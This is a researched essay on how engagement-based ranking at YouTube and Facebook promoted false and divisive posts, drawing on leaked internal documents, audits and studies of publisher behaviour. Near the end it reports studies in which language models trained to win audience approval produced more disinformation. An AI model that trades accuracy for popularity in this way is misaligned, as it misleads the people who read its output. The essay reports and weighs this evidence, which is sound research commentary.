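By early 2018 YouTube's managers were also worried about videos that were bad but didn't break the rules. Johanna Wright, a vice president of product management, told Thompson that people were "watching things that we weren't happy with them watching", citing flat-earth videos as an example. In January 2019 YouTube (2019) announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as videos promoting phony miracle cures, saying the Earth is flat or making false claims about the September 11 attacks. Scientific American reported that the company expected the change to affect fewer than 1% of videos.

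To find these videos, YouTube wrote about three dozen questions for human raters, such as whether a video contained an unsubstantiated conspiracy theory or contradicted expert consensus. Up to nine people rated each video, and doctors rated the medical ones. Engineers then trained software on tens of thousands of these ratings. The software scored how borderline each video was, based on its title, description, comments and transcript, and on what else its viewers watched. The recommender used this score along with its other signals.

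The raters often disagreed about videos on contentious politics, so the software learned not to act on them. The change could therefore work well against claims that the moon landing was faked, but much less well against a false claim that half the country believes.

YouTube said that watch time from recommendations of borderline videos had fallen 50% by the summer and 70% by December. Mark Sargent, a flat-earth campaigner who had credited recommendations with much of his success, saw new viewers slow to a trickle in January. Chaslot called the decision "a great victory which will save thousands", according to Tubefilter's *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube's Decision To Stop Recommending Conspiracy* (2019). The change supports part of his story, since executives who had seen YouTube's own data concluded that the recommender was promoting such videos and needed a separate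 signal to stop it. But it doesn't show whether they blamed watch time.

### What audits found

The most detailed outside check on the 2019 change is *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020), though it isn't fully independent because Chaslot co-wrote it. The researchers collected more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months. Every day their program took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and recorded the first 20 recommendations beside it. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos and used software to estimate how many were conspiratorial. In a test against human judgement, 78% of the videos the software flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of all the conspiratorial videos.

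Nearly 10% of the recommendations were conspiratorial at the peak in late 2018. The share fell to a low of about 3% in early June 2019, which broadly agrees with YouTube's figures. But when the researchers gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, the share rebounded after May, and by February 2020 it was only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the change. This doesn't contradict YouTube's 70% figure, because the company measured time spent watching and used its own definition of borderline content.

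Faddoul and colleagues also found few videos about the three subjects YouTube had named in its announcement, but other conspiracy theories still appeared regularly. They suspected that YouTube watched the well-publicised subjects more closely. If so, counting only flat-earth videos after 2019 would have made the recommender look better than it was.

Like AlgoTransparency, the study used no viewing history, so it couldn't test whether YouTube leads an individual viewer step by step towards more extreme material. YouTube objected that the study didn't reflect how people really watch. Later work gives the step-by-step theory less support than Chaslot's early findings might suggest. Platformer's *Rethinking the power of the YouTube algorithm* reports a study that found the far right was growing on YouTube, but not because of recommendations. People can also reach far-right channels through search,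 subscriptions and links from other sites.

Recommendations can still expose people to bad videos they never looked for. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2024), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, found that YouTube showed users many videos unrelated to their interests. These often included harmful ones, such as health misinformation and videos featuring Andrew Tate, a misogynistic influencer under investigation for sexual crimes. Chaslot saw a different failure on the bus, where his fellow passenger was getting more of what he had already chosen to watch.

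## What did Facebook's own researchers find?

Outsiders can check much more about Facebook than about YouTube, which hasn't published the tests needed to verify most of what Chaslot reported. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, gave Congress more than 1,300 internal documents, which hundreds of journalists later obtained. The documents include test results, proposals, and arguments among staff about how to rank the feed.

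The documents Haugen passed on are good evidence of what Facebook's employees knew and what its executives decided. They are much weaker evidence of Facebook's effect on society, because the company's experiments compared groups of users who all lived in the same society. They also aren't a random sample. Haugen wanted to expose harm, so she may have been less likely to pass on a study that found none. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists the documents that the news site Gizmodo has published since April 2022, after outside experts helped to redact them. Gizmodo left out two notes from a series about MSI because they contained sensitive information about the company. Some of the other documents give only one employee's opinion.

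### Two reasons for MSI

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from "helping you find relevant content" to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions", as Fortune (2018) reported. The feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands. He publicly gave well-being as the reason, citing research suggesting that watching videos and reading passively was worse for people than interacting with others.

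Facebook staff also worried about the fall in comments, likes and reshares during 2017. People had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Hagey and Horwitz quote a data scientist who wrote in 2020 that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the cause.

The two reasons are compatible, and an employee gave both in an internal training video. The employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and said people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But MSI, the metric Facebook chose, fits the internal reason better because it mostly counted the kinds of action that had been falling.

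### Did users like the new feed?

In the summer of 2018 Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Hagey and Horwitz present this as an early sign of trouble, but Cunningham and colleagues cite other leaked results that make this less clear. In a 2018 test that kept some users on the old ranking, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, or one more person for every 200. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had been kept off it for six months.

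I trust the holdout results more on this point. Someone who thinks her feed has got worse may be reacting to the news, to her friends posting less, or to the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, which broke that March. All of these would have affected the holdout group too. The comparison suggests that MSI made little difference to the average user, for better or worse, so it didn't measurably achieve the goal Zuckerberg had announced.

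Facebook's data scientists came to believe, though, that the average was hiding damage to one part of the feed. A user whose feed is mostly family photos might hardly notice if the few political posts she sees became much worse. One team wrote that the new ranking was having "unhealthy side effects" on important parts of the feed, including political posts and news. The team was partly responding to a complaint from BuzzFeed's chief executive that the ranking rewarded divisive posts.

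### Falsehood in the reshares

The researchers traced much of the problem to reshares, which MSI rewarded heavily. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," they wrote. The new ranking also favored posts shared by close connections, which one memo reported were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, the harm from rewarding reshares and comments outweighed this benefit.

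In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting deep reshares, which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. He pointed out that harmful posts could go viral before Facebook caught them. Posts are probably also harder to judge when they come from strangers. Someone who sees a friend's own claim about a vaccine may know whether that friend is a nurse or a crank, but if the claim reaches her after four reshares, she is unlikely to know anything about the person who wrote it.

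Facebook's data scientists later focused on a part of the ranking called downstream MSI, which gave a post credit for the comments and shares Facebook expected it to get further along a chain of reshares.

For example, suppose a woman might see either a health department notice or an alarming rumour. The numbers below are invented:

| | Notice | Rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Points expected from her own reactions | 0.30 | 0.20 |
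| Chance that she reshares it | 1% | 2% |
| Points expected further down the chain if she does | 5 | 20 |
| Downstream credit | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | **0.35** | **0.60** |

The notice would rank first on her predicted reactions alone, but the downstream credit puts the rumour on top. If the ranker's prediction of the chain is correct, the rumour also appears in more feeds, where it can receive the same kind of credit again.

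Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for health and "civic" posts (Facebook's word for posts about politics and public affairs) helped limit the spread of false ones, and Facebook made this change in the spring of 2020. The tests are better evidence than the finding about reshares because they measured the effect of changing the ranking. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how much the spread of false posts fell.

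The change relied on software to recognise civic and health posts. In *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, a Facebook team working on societal violence wrote that the software missed many civic posts in many of the countries the company considered at risk of unrest. The team therefore planned to test removing the downstream credit for shares from all posts, whatever their subject. It would also test slowing down posts that were spreading quickly from share to share, and ranking deep reshares lower. Each of the three changes would go to 1% of users in most of the highest-risk countries for a month, with another 1% as a control group.

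The team thought these methods were also easier to defend, because they didn't require Facebook to judge individual posts. A colleague asked whether deep reshares were also linked to misinformation outside the United States, since all the evidence cited was from the United States. Someone replied that Facebook had already limited deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found that this reduced inflammatory content. The note announces the experiment, so it doesn't include the results.

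### Stepanov's proposal and Zuckerberg's answer

Anna Stepanov led a team that worked on false and divisive content. In April 2020 she briefed Zuckerberg on several proposals, including extending the civic and health change to other kinds of posts. She wrote to her colleagues afterwards that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad" with it. He was open to testing the idea, but she reported his condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

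This condition was difficult to meet because the downstream credit rewarded posts for comments and reshares, which MSI also counted. Removing the credit would very probably lower MSI. Facebook had introduced MSI in the name of well-being, but the metric was now a reason to keep a feature that the company's own tests had linked to false posts. The word "material" did leave room for a small loss. It is hard to say how much engagement Zuckerberg was protecting, because Hagey and Horwitz don't estimate how much the wider change would have reduced it.

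Lars Backstrom, by then a vice president of engineering, answered that people will find ways to exploit any system that optimises for something, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and limit the damage. Stepanov's team was doing this work, so Backstrom's point, though reasonable in general, didn't address whether executives would accept the team's advice when it would reduce engagement. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, replied, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. He was right about that, but the memos claimed only that the change had made some kinds of posts worse.

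### What an angry face was worth

Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button in 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017, each counted as much as five likes in the ranking, though the company told the news site Mashable that they counted "a little more than likes". Facebook again reasoned that more effort from the user means a stronger response.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes one employee's warning that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, political misinformation, toxic political posts and health misinformation, including anti-vaccine posts. That year staff proposed cutting the weight of several reactions to that of a like, or to nothing. The proposal was close to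 a worldwide launch when someone stopped it. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution won out", meaning that the company had preferred not to treat some emotions as better than others.

Facebook lowered the weights in stages:

| | Angry reaction, in likes | Love reaction, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

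Wolfe (2021) objects in *If You Think Facebook Is Full of Dubious Outrage-Bait* that critics left out the love reaction. It had the same weight as the angry reaction until September 2020, and people used it about 25 times as often (11 billion clicks a week compared with 429 million). Facebook therefore gave far more credit for love than for anger across the whole site.

This is a useful correction to the idea that Facebook was built to reward rage, but it doesn't address the data scientists' concern about particular posts. Angry reactions can be rare across the site and still determine which of two posts ranks higher. Suppose a charity's post gets 200 likes and 20 loves, while a false story gets 50 likes and 60 angry faces. If a like is worth one point and every other reaction five, the charity's post earns 300 points and the false story 350. If the angry face is worth zero, the false story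 earns only 50.

Wolfe also points out that people can be angry for good reasons, for example about a video of police abuse. Some Facebook employees similarly argued that posts that cause anger might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Some people also used the angry face to show that they disliked the post itself. Zuckerberg had publicly encouraged one user to do this, although it would have led Facebook to show similar posts more often.

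When Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. If the zero weight was responsible, the company could have made the change earlier with little or no loss of activity. But some of the improvement may have come from other changes it made at around the same time. It raised the weights on love and sad reactions, and it stopped counting single-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes and which people had been posting to game the ranking.

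Dani Lever, a Facebook spokesperson, said the company keeps working to understand which posts create negative experiences so that it can show them less, and gave posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions as an example. Her statement describes the policy after 2020 fairly well, but doesn't explain why the company took more than a year to act on what its researchers found in 2019.

### Quality, reach and "bad for the world"

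Angry reactions are only one kind of engagement. A 2019 internal analysis compared overall predicted engagement with Facebook's own measure of quality, the Feed Unified Scoring System. Posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite this analysis from a report by Jeff Allen, one of their co-authors, but don't say how strong the relationship was.

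Facebook also asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". A 2020 analysis found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 percent, got fewer "good" answers and more "bad" ones than average. The New York Times reported a similar result in *Roiled by election, Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth*, a November 2020 article about a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)".

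Survey answers like these don't test accuracy directly, but they may still reflect it. Cunningham and colleagues mention former employees' claim that Facebook chose this wording because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A question about what is good for the world also sounds more neutral than one about falsehood, which might have made it easier for the company to defend demoting posts based on the answers.

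The result about reach doesn't show that engagement-based ranking was the cause. The posts with the widest reach are mostly public ones about news, politics and celebrities, while an ordinary post might be a photo of somebody's garden. Users would probably call more of the public posts bad for the world even in a chronological feed. A fairer test would compare political posts that spread widely with political posts that didn't.

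### Zuckerberg on posts near the line

In his November 2018 note *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, Zuckerberg wrote that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people tend to engage with it, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Facebook's researchers had found this in almost every category they looked at. For example, photos that stopped just short of nudity got more engagement, and so did offensive posts that stopped just short of hate speech.

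He argued that stricter rules wouldn't solve this, because the pattern appeared wherever Facebook drew the line. If the company banned revealing photos, the most engaging photos it still allowed would be the ones almost revealing enough to ban. He proposed ranking posts lower the closer they got to the line, so that provocative posts would reach fewer people than mild ones and nobody would gain by making provocative ones. He named clickbait and misinformation as the main targets.

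Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, took the note as an admission that the algorithms reward inflammatory content. Zuckerberg wrote only that people respond to such content more, as they do to tabloids and cable news. That still matters, because if people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, a system that ranks by predicted engagement will tend to promote those posts unless something else holds them back. MIT Technology Review's *Mark Zuckerberg still won’t address the root cause of Facebook’s misinformation problem* reported that Congresswoman Debbie Dingell later asked Zuckerberg at a hearing whether his statement was still accurate.

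The penalty he proposed depends on software that recognises bad posts, and Hao explains that this software always lags behind new falsehoods. A model trained to detect Holocaust denial can't immediately detect denial of the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. It needs thousands of examples of the new kind of denial, and by the time it has them, the falsehood has already spread.

The penalty could also fail even when the software worked. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion. Facebook often penalised a post by halving its score, but the highest-scoring posts could still easily reach the top of a feed with half a billion. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote.

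A former researcher told Hao that the policy team under Joel Kaplan, the company's highest-ranking Republican, once blocked a detector of medical misinformation. The detector had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, but it affected conservatives more than liberals, and the team wanted the effects to be equal. The researcher said that this change would have left the detector with no impact on the actual problem. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that it routinely interfered with such work, but wouldn't comment on the record about the misinformation models. If the researcher is right, Facebook turned down fixes for political reasons as well as to protect engagement. In January 2025 Meta went further and told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*.

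### "Study after study"

A former AI researcher who joined Facebook in 2018 made the strongest claim about polarisation, speaking to Hao anonymously. He said his team had run "study after study" and kept finding that models that maximise engagement increase polarisation. The team tracked how strongly users agreed or disagreed on various issues, what they engaged with, and how their positions changed. Whatever the issue, he said, the models learned to show people increasingly extreme views, and over time the users "measurably become more polarized".

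Hao doesn't give the number of users, the size of the effect or the comparison group for any of these studies. If the team only followed people over time, it couldn't separate the feed's effect from that of an election campaign or of people seeking out more extreme pages on their own. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the experiments Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which ranking changes rarely shifted polarisation enough to measure. The researcher may have seen better evidence than Hao could print, but readers can't assess it.

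An earlier inquiry is better documented but reached a weaker conclusion. In 2017 Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, set up a task force to find out whether maximising engagement contributed to political polarisation. It found that the two were correlated, and concluded that reducing polarisation would mean accepting less engagement. It suggested several changes, such as recommending a wider range of groups, and acknowledged that some were "antigrowth". Facebook did not adopt most of them, and the task force disbanded.

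After the Wall Street Journal reported this in 2020, Facebook replied in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) that the research had informed dozens of other changes, including the 2018 move to put friends and family ahead of news. That was a strange example, because in April 2019 the data scientist who wanted to limit deep reshares had reported that recent ranking changes favouring reshares were leading political operatives and publishers to rely more on negativity.

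### Staff who spoke under their own names

Named witnesses are easier to hold to account, but most offer less evidence than the documents do. Shortly after the 2016 election, former employee Bobby Goodlatte wrote that the feed optimises for engagement and that "bullshit is highly engaging", according to Tubefilter. He made this criticism more than a year before MSI, but gave no figures.

Roddy Lindsay joined Facebook as a data scientist in 2007 and first worked on the News Feed algorithm. In *I Designed Algorithms at Facebook. Here’s How to Regulate Them*, he argues that platforms make money by keeping people engaged, so their feeds will go on promoting the most inflammatory posts however hard the safety teams work. He adds that the people who build these systems barely understand their effects. The essay is mostly about incentives and doesn't describe any test he saw at Facebook. In a radio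 interview published by WFAE (2021), he said he uses Twitter's chronological feed and finds it more boring but a better reflection of the people in his life.

James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped MSI would bring people closer together, but that the platform had become too complex for the company to foresee how the change might backfire. This seems to me the most believable account of the original decision. It is less convincing for the company's decisions in 2020, because by then staff had told executives about specific problems and offered specific fixes.

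Haugen relies the most on documents. In the House January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), she describes a series of studies in which Facebook's researchers opened test accounts with no friends and fairly moderate interests, then clicked on whatever Facebook suggested. One account, called Carol, got a recommendation for QAnon, a conspiracy movement, in less than a week. Haugen told the committee that this would keep happening as long as meaningful social interactions (MSI) and downstream MSI were core parts of the ranking.

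The Carol study shows that Facebook's recommendations could lead to extreme material quickly, and that the company knew it. It doesn't test Haugen's explanation, because nobody ran the same account with MSI switched off. The researchers were also looking largely at recommended groups and pages, which Facebook chooses separately from the order of posts in the feed. Engagement still affected these recommendations, since Haugen says Facebook treated groups with a lot of engagement as better. But Carol, like Chaslot's program, accepted every suggestion, so most real users would probably take longer to reach QAnon, if they reached it at all.

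Haugen also cited a 2016 finding that about 65% of people who joined neo-Nazi groups in Germany did so because Facebook recommended the groups. Hao, citing a presentation by Monica Lee, a company researcher, gives the figure as 64% of all joins to extremist groups. This alarming figure is hard to interpret without the equivalent share for other kinds of groups. If recommendations also accounted for 64% of joins to gardening groups, Facebook was promoting groups in general and had failed to exclude the extremist ones, whereas a gardening figure of 20% would mean its software was favouring extremism.

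Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had better technical knowledge than any of these critics. His team's methods for predicting clicks on adverts became the model for predicting likes and shares in the feed, and he later ran the company's Responsible AI team. Hao interviewed him a month after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. He said that people would spread lies and hate whether or not Facebook used AI. When she asked whether he really believed that the algorithms had done nothing to change the problem, he twice answered, "I don't know."

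## How did ranking displace editors and change what publishers produce?

Facebook's researchers mostly studied how ranking treats posts that already exist. Ranking can also affect which posts people write, because publishers, political parties and ordinary users can see which of their posts do well. Newspaper writers get a similar signal from their editor, but editors also choose stories for reasons other than their appeal.

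### What an editor does

A newspaper editor has four main jobs. A ranked feed takes over the first two and mostly drops the others:

| Job | Newspaper | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Select | An editor picks from the stories the paper could run | Software picks from the available posts |
| Order | The editor weighs importance as well as appeal | Software goes mainly by predicted engagement |
| Check | Staff check stories before printing them | Nobody checks most posts, and fact-checkers usually arrive after a post has spread |
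| Answer for errors | The paper prints corrections and risks lawsuits and lost subscribers | The platform may demote the post, but leaves responsibility for the claim with whoever posted it |

An essay on algorithms and social trust from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how the selection and distribution of content have passed from people such as chief editors to a mix of software and human decisions at a few dominant companies. No team of editors could read everything people post on Facebook, and the essay also gives the favourable view that algorithms let platforms handle enormous amounts of material in a democratic spirit.

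The venture capital firm Slow Ventures argues in a newsletter that a feed shouldn't be held to a newspaper's standards, because a newspaper has a single voice and its owner carries the reputational and financial risk for everything it prints, while a social network only connects other people's voices with an audience. This fairly describes who writes the posts, but the platform still decides which voices reach which people. And if the platform doesn't carry the risk of a false post, that risk falls on the poster, and many posters have little to lose.

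### Why a newspaper passes up its most clickable falsehood

Suppose a newspaper has 100,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month. A false headline about a vaccine would bring in 50,000 extra visits, worth $1,000 in advertising. If just 100 subscribers, or one in a thousand, discover that the headline was false and cancel, the paper loses $1,000 every month until it replaces them. This gives it a financial reason not to run the headline.

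A Facebook page that runs the same headline also earns $1,000. But it has no subscribers who could cancel if they felt cheated. Most of its readers came across it in their feeds, and the feed can show its next post to different people. Unless Facebook lowers the page's rank, the page loses no money by publishing the falsehood. The honest and dishonest publishers in Cunningham's model could be the same sort of people with different sources of income.

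The newspaper's incentive to avoid false headlines also works only if subscribers find out that a headline was false and care, and a partisan paper's subscribers may do neither. A newspaper that gets most of its readers through Facebook has much the same incentives as the page.

Myanmar may show what happens when pages with little to lose can earn money. In a later article, Hao (2021) reports that six of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement there in 2015 were legitimate media. Facebook's Instant Articles program, which let publishers earn money from their articles, opened worldwide in 2016. A year later, only two of the top ten publishers were legitimate, and by 2018 none were. The payments and the ranking worked together, so these figures can't show how much each contributed.

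### Facebook backs away from "quality"

Facebook once employed a team of curators to do part of an editor's job, helping to choose the trending topics listed beside the feed. In 2016 former curators alleged that colleagues had kept conservative stories off the list, and critics attacked the company for using human judgement to choose the topics. Cunningham writes that Facebook then replaced many projects involving human judgement with automatic systems. In 2020 it told News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority", and to talk only about what users preferred.

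Cunningham gives two reasons why platforms were slow to improve quality. First, predicting engagement is a well-defined problem, and engineers can easily check whether they have improved at it, but it is hard to prove that a quality score is right. Many engineers also consider it paternalistic to overrule what users click on. The second reason is political, since companies are afraid of appearing to take sides.

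Platforms still wanted to get rid of bad posts, and they often did it indirectly. Suppose posts that pass through long chains of reshares are often false. A platform could train software to recognise false posts, using the length of the chain as one clue among many, and demote only the posts it flags. Cunningham says platforms often demote every post that fits the pattern instead. This is less accurate, because it also demotes true posts that spread the same way, but nobody at the company has to call a particular post false.

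Automation didn't protect Facebook from accusations of bias. In June 2018 leading Republicans met Facebook executives to complain about changes to the ranking. Brad Parscale, the digital strategist for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook used "healthy" as a cover for reducing the spread of conservative videos. He had an obvious interest in those videos, but he was right that someone at Facebook had to decide what counted as healthy.

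### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain about that year's switch to MSI. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. If every comment had counted as significant, the comments alone would have earned as many MSI points as 480,000 likes.

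BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care had trouble getting attention. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He also saw the new ranking rewarding junk science, very disturbing news and gross images. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, so he had a commercial reason to object, but his complaint is more believable because it was about one of his own company's successes.

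Political parties gave Facebook similar accounts. In an April 2019 report, two of the company's researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from half to 80% because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers wrote that these parties "claim that they 'try not to,'" but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

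A party that attacks its opponents may find it convenient to blame an algorithm, and the researchers reported the Polish team's own estimate rather than a count of its posts. Still, parties in several countries gave similar accounts, which fit the points Facebook was awarding.

Other evidence from this period is consistent with these accounts but can't confirm them. Media Matters' *Under Facebook’s new algorithm, conservative meme pages are outperforming all political news* reports that right-leaning meme pages began posting fewer links right after Facebook announced the change in January 2018, and generally gained interactions afterwards. Media Matters is a liberal campaign group, but the timing suggests that these pages were adapting to the change. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) cites data from NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, showing that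 engagement in early 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018. Stories on abortion, religion and guns did well. Four of the fifteen stories on one of its lists were versions of a claim about New York's abortion law that the fact-checker PolitiFact had rated false. Nieman Lab points out that these stories might have done well without help from the ranking.

### Copying what already works

In a series of internal analyses in 2019, Jeff Allen, then a Facebook employee, found that "troll farms", organised groups that post provocative or false material, ran a substantial share of Facebook's top pages and groups. They mainly reposted other people's posts that had already got a lot of engagement, so they didn't need to work out what the ranking rewarded.

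Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) reports that troll farms in Eastern Europe ran pages aimed mainly at Christians, Black Americans and Native Americans, including the largest Christian American page on Facebook. According to a University of Sydney summary, the troll farms operated mainly from Kosovo and Macedonia, and 75% of the people they reached had never followed any of their pages. Facebook's ranking had shown those people the posts.

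Copying works because the original audience has already tested a post's appeal. If one in a hundred original posts becomes popular, someone who writes original posts needs about a hundred attempts for each success. Someone who copies only popular posts might succeed one time in five, and would need only about five attempts. The copier doesn't need to know anything about American Christians, or whether the post is true.

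The reach figure doesn't measure influence, and many of the copied posts may have been harmless. But copying can still hurt the people who write the originals. Cunningham thinks Facebook drove good creators to Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok partly by letting copies spread. Facebook then tried to attract creators by paying them, which he says often backfired because the people who post for money are often the wrong ones.

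### What experiments on single users can miss

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that researchers have focused too much on whether a ranked feed changes the person reading it. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment". It rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the messages available to everyone gradually change.

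The Polish party shows why this matters for experiments. Suppose researchers move 1,000 Poles to a chronological feed and leave everyone else on the ranked one. The party still writes for the millions with ranked feeds, so 80% of its posts are negative whichever feed a person has. If the ranking shows the party's positive and negative posts equally often, the researchers will find no difference between the two groups, even though, by the party's own account, the ranking has raised the negative share by 30 percentage points. The experiment can't detect that increase because it affected both groups.

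This could explain why short experiments often find little effect, but it would also let a critic explain away almost any disappointing result. Clementson's article is a commentary, and his argument needs separate evidence that publishers respond to ranking and that their posts get worse when they do.

Mathematical models suggest that ranking could improve or worsen what creators produce. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) describes a game in which creators compete for engagement by investing in quality, tricks such as clickbait, or both. In equilibrium, creators who invest more in quality also use more tricks, a pattern the paper also finds in Twitter data. In this model, ranking by engagement encourages some good work, but users would sometimes be better off with random recommendations. In another model, *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022), creators make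 posts with broad appeal if the platform often tries out posts whose appeal is uncertain, and more specialised posts if it rarely does.

### Newspaper headlines after a ranking change

Shen (2025) tests the argument more directly in *Platforms as Editors* by comparing the print and online headlines of the same articles at eleven American newspapers. The paper measures a headline's slant by its use of phrases more common among Democrats or Republicans in Congress. On 19 July 2022 Facebook announced that it had reduced political content in the feed, partly by giving less weight to shares and comments on political posts. This gave newspapers less reason to rewrite headlines to suit Facebook's ranking, if they had been doing so.

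Each point of slant in a print headline was associated with a gap of about 0.71 points between the print and online versions in the three weeks before the announcement, and about 0.41 in the three weeks after. Average views fell by 27%, but engagement per view hardly changed, so readers' tastes probably hadn't shifted. Shen found no similar change around other dates, when Facebook had announced nothing. Newsrooms seem to have responded to the ranking within weeks.

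However, the online headlines moved closer to the print ones without necessarily becoming less partisan. Before the announcement, each point of slant in a print headline was associated with 0.34 points in the online version, compared with 0.62 afterwards. Online headlines for stories with slanted print headlines therefore became more slanted relative to those for other stories, apparently because newspapers rewrote the print headlines less. The headlines' emotional tone showed no clear change.

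The measure of slant is also crude. The New York Times used "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act" online and "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act" in print. The measure scored the online headline as strongly left-leaning and the print one as neutral, although many readers would think "dismantling" sounds more hostile than "repeal."

Shen then uses a model to estimate that Facebook's ranking roughly tripled the reward for slant compared with what readers' own preferences would have produced. Without this extra reward, Shen estimates, about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online would disappear. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that newspapers gain from adding slant only through views and engagement on Facebook. The estimates also measure slant rather than falsehood, and a slanted headline can be true.

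### AI-written posts

People can now use language models to write posts for engagement. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used AI-detection software to score nearly a million LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, from June 2025 to February 2026, on a scale from 0 (no sign of AI writing) to 1 (the most). Among posts by the same author, each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 1.5% more engagement, which would come to about 16% over the whole scale.

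The posts with more AI writing were longer, had fewer links, ended with a question less often and asked readers to comment, share or follow more often. Length accounted for about 60% of the extra engagement and having fewer links for about a third, while the other two differences together accounted for less than 5%. Wu and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, but a post without a link is harder for readers to check.

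Authors who increased their use of AI got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of the period and posted 10.7% more often. They may have been putting more effort into LinkedIn overall, including by using AI. The study also doesn't show that they were trying to game the ranking. But they could see their engagement rise, which would give them a reason to keep using AI even if readers say in surveys that they dislike AI "slop".

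In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts that would win an audience. The models wrote pairs of posts about real news articles, and twenty simulated users, played by another model, chose the post they preferred in each pair. The researchers then trained each model on the winning posts and, in one version, on the users' comments.

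With the comments included, the results for the two models were:

| | Contests won against the untrained version | Posts with disinformation, before training | Posts with disinformation, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's summary gives only Qwen's result for disinformation on social media, a 188.6% increase. Llama also became more popular, but its disinformation fell, so training for popularity can make a model less truthful but doesn't always. One false post, by a model trained with the comments, changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, an error readers could notice only by checking the article. Only a simulated audience judged the social media posts, and its tastes may differ from those of real people.

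In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used real people's votes to train a model to predict which Reddit comments would score well, then used its predictions to train other models. Those models got better at recognising humour, but their factual accuracy fell in nearly all conditions, even when they were trained on ordinary chat conversations instead of Reddit posts. This suggests that rewarding what Reddit users vote for can itself make a model less accurate, although Scott and Roberts also suggest that the models may have forgotten facts during the extra training.

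### The case against editors

Newspapers also adapted to their audiences long before feeds existed. Shen cites earlier research which found that American newspapers adjusted their slant to suit their readers, and that outlets could give very different impressions of the same facts through word choice. Print headlines are not a neutral baseline, because editors had subscribers to please. People whom those subscribers disliked or ignored could have trouble getting into the paper at all.

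A ranked feed can give such people an audience. Shen cites a 2024 survey in which 21% of American adults, and 37% of those under 30, said they regularly got news from influencers on social media. Newspaper editors would probably never have published most of these influencers. A local doctor who writes a clear post about a vaccine can reach thousands of strangers without persuading an editor to print it, and so can someone who says that the vaccine damages the heart.

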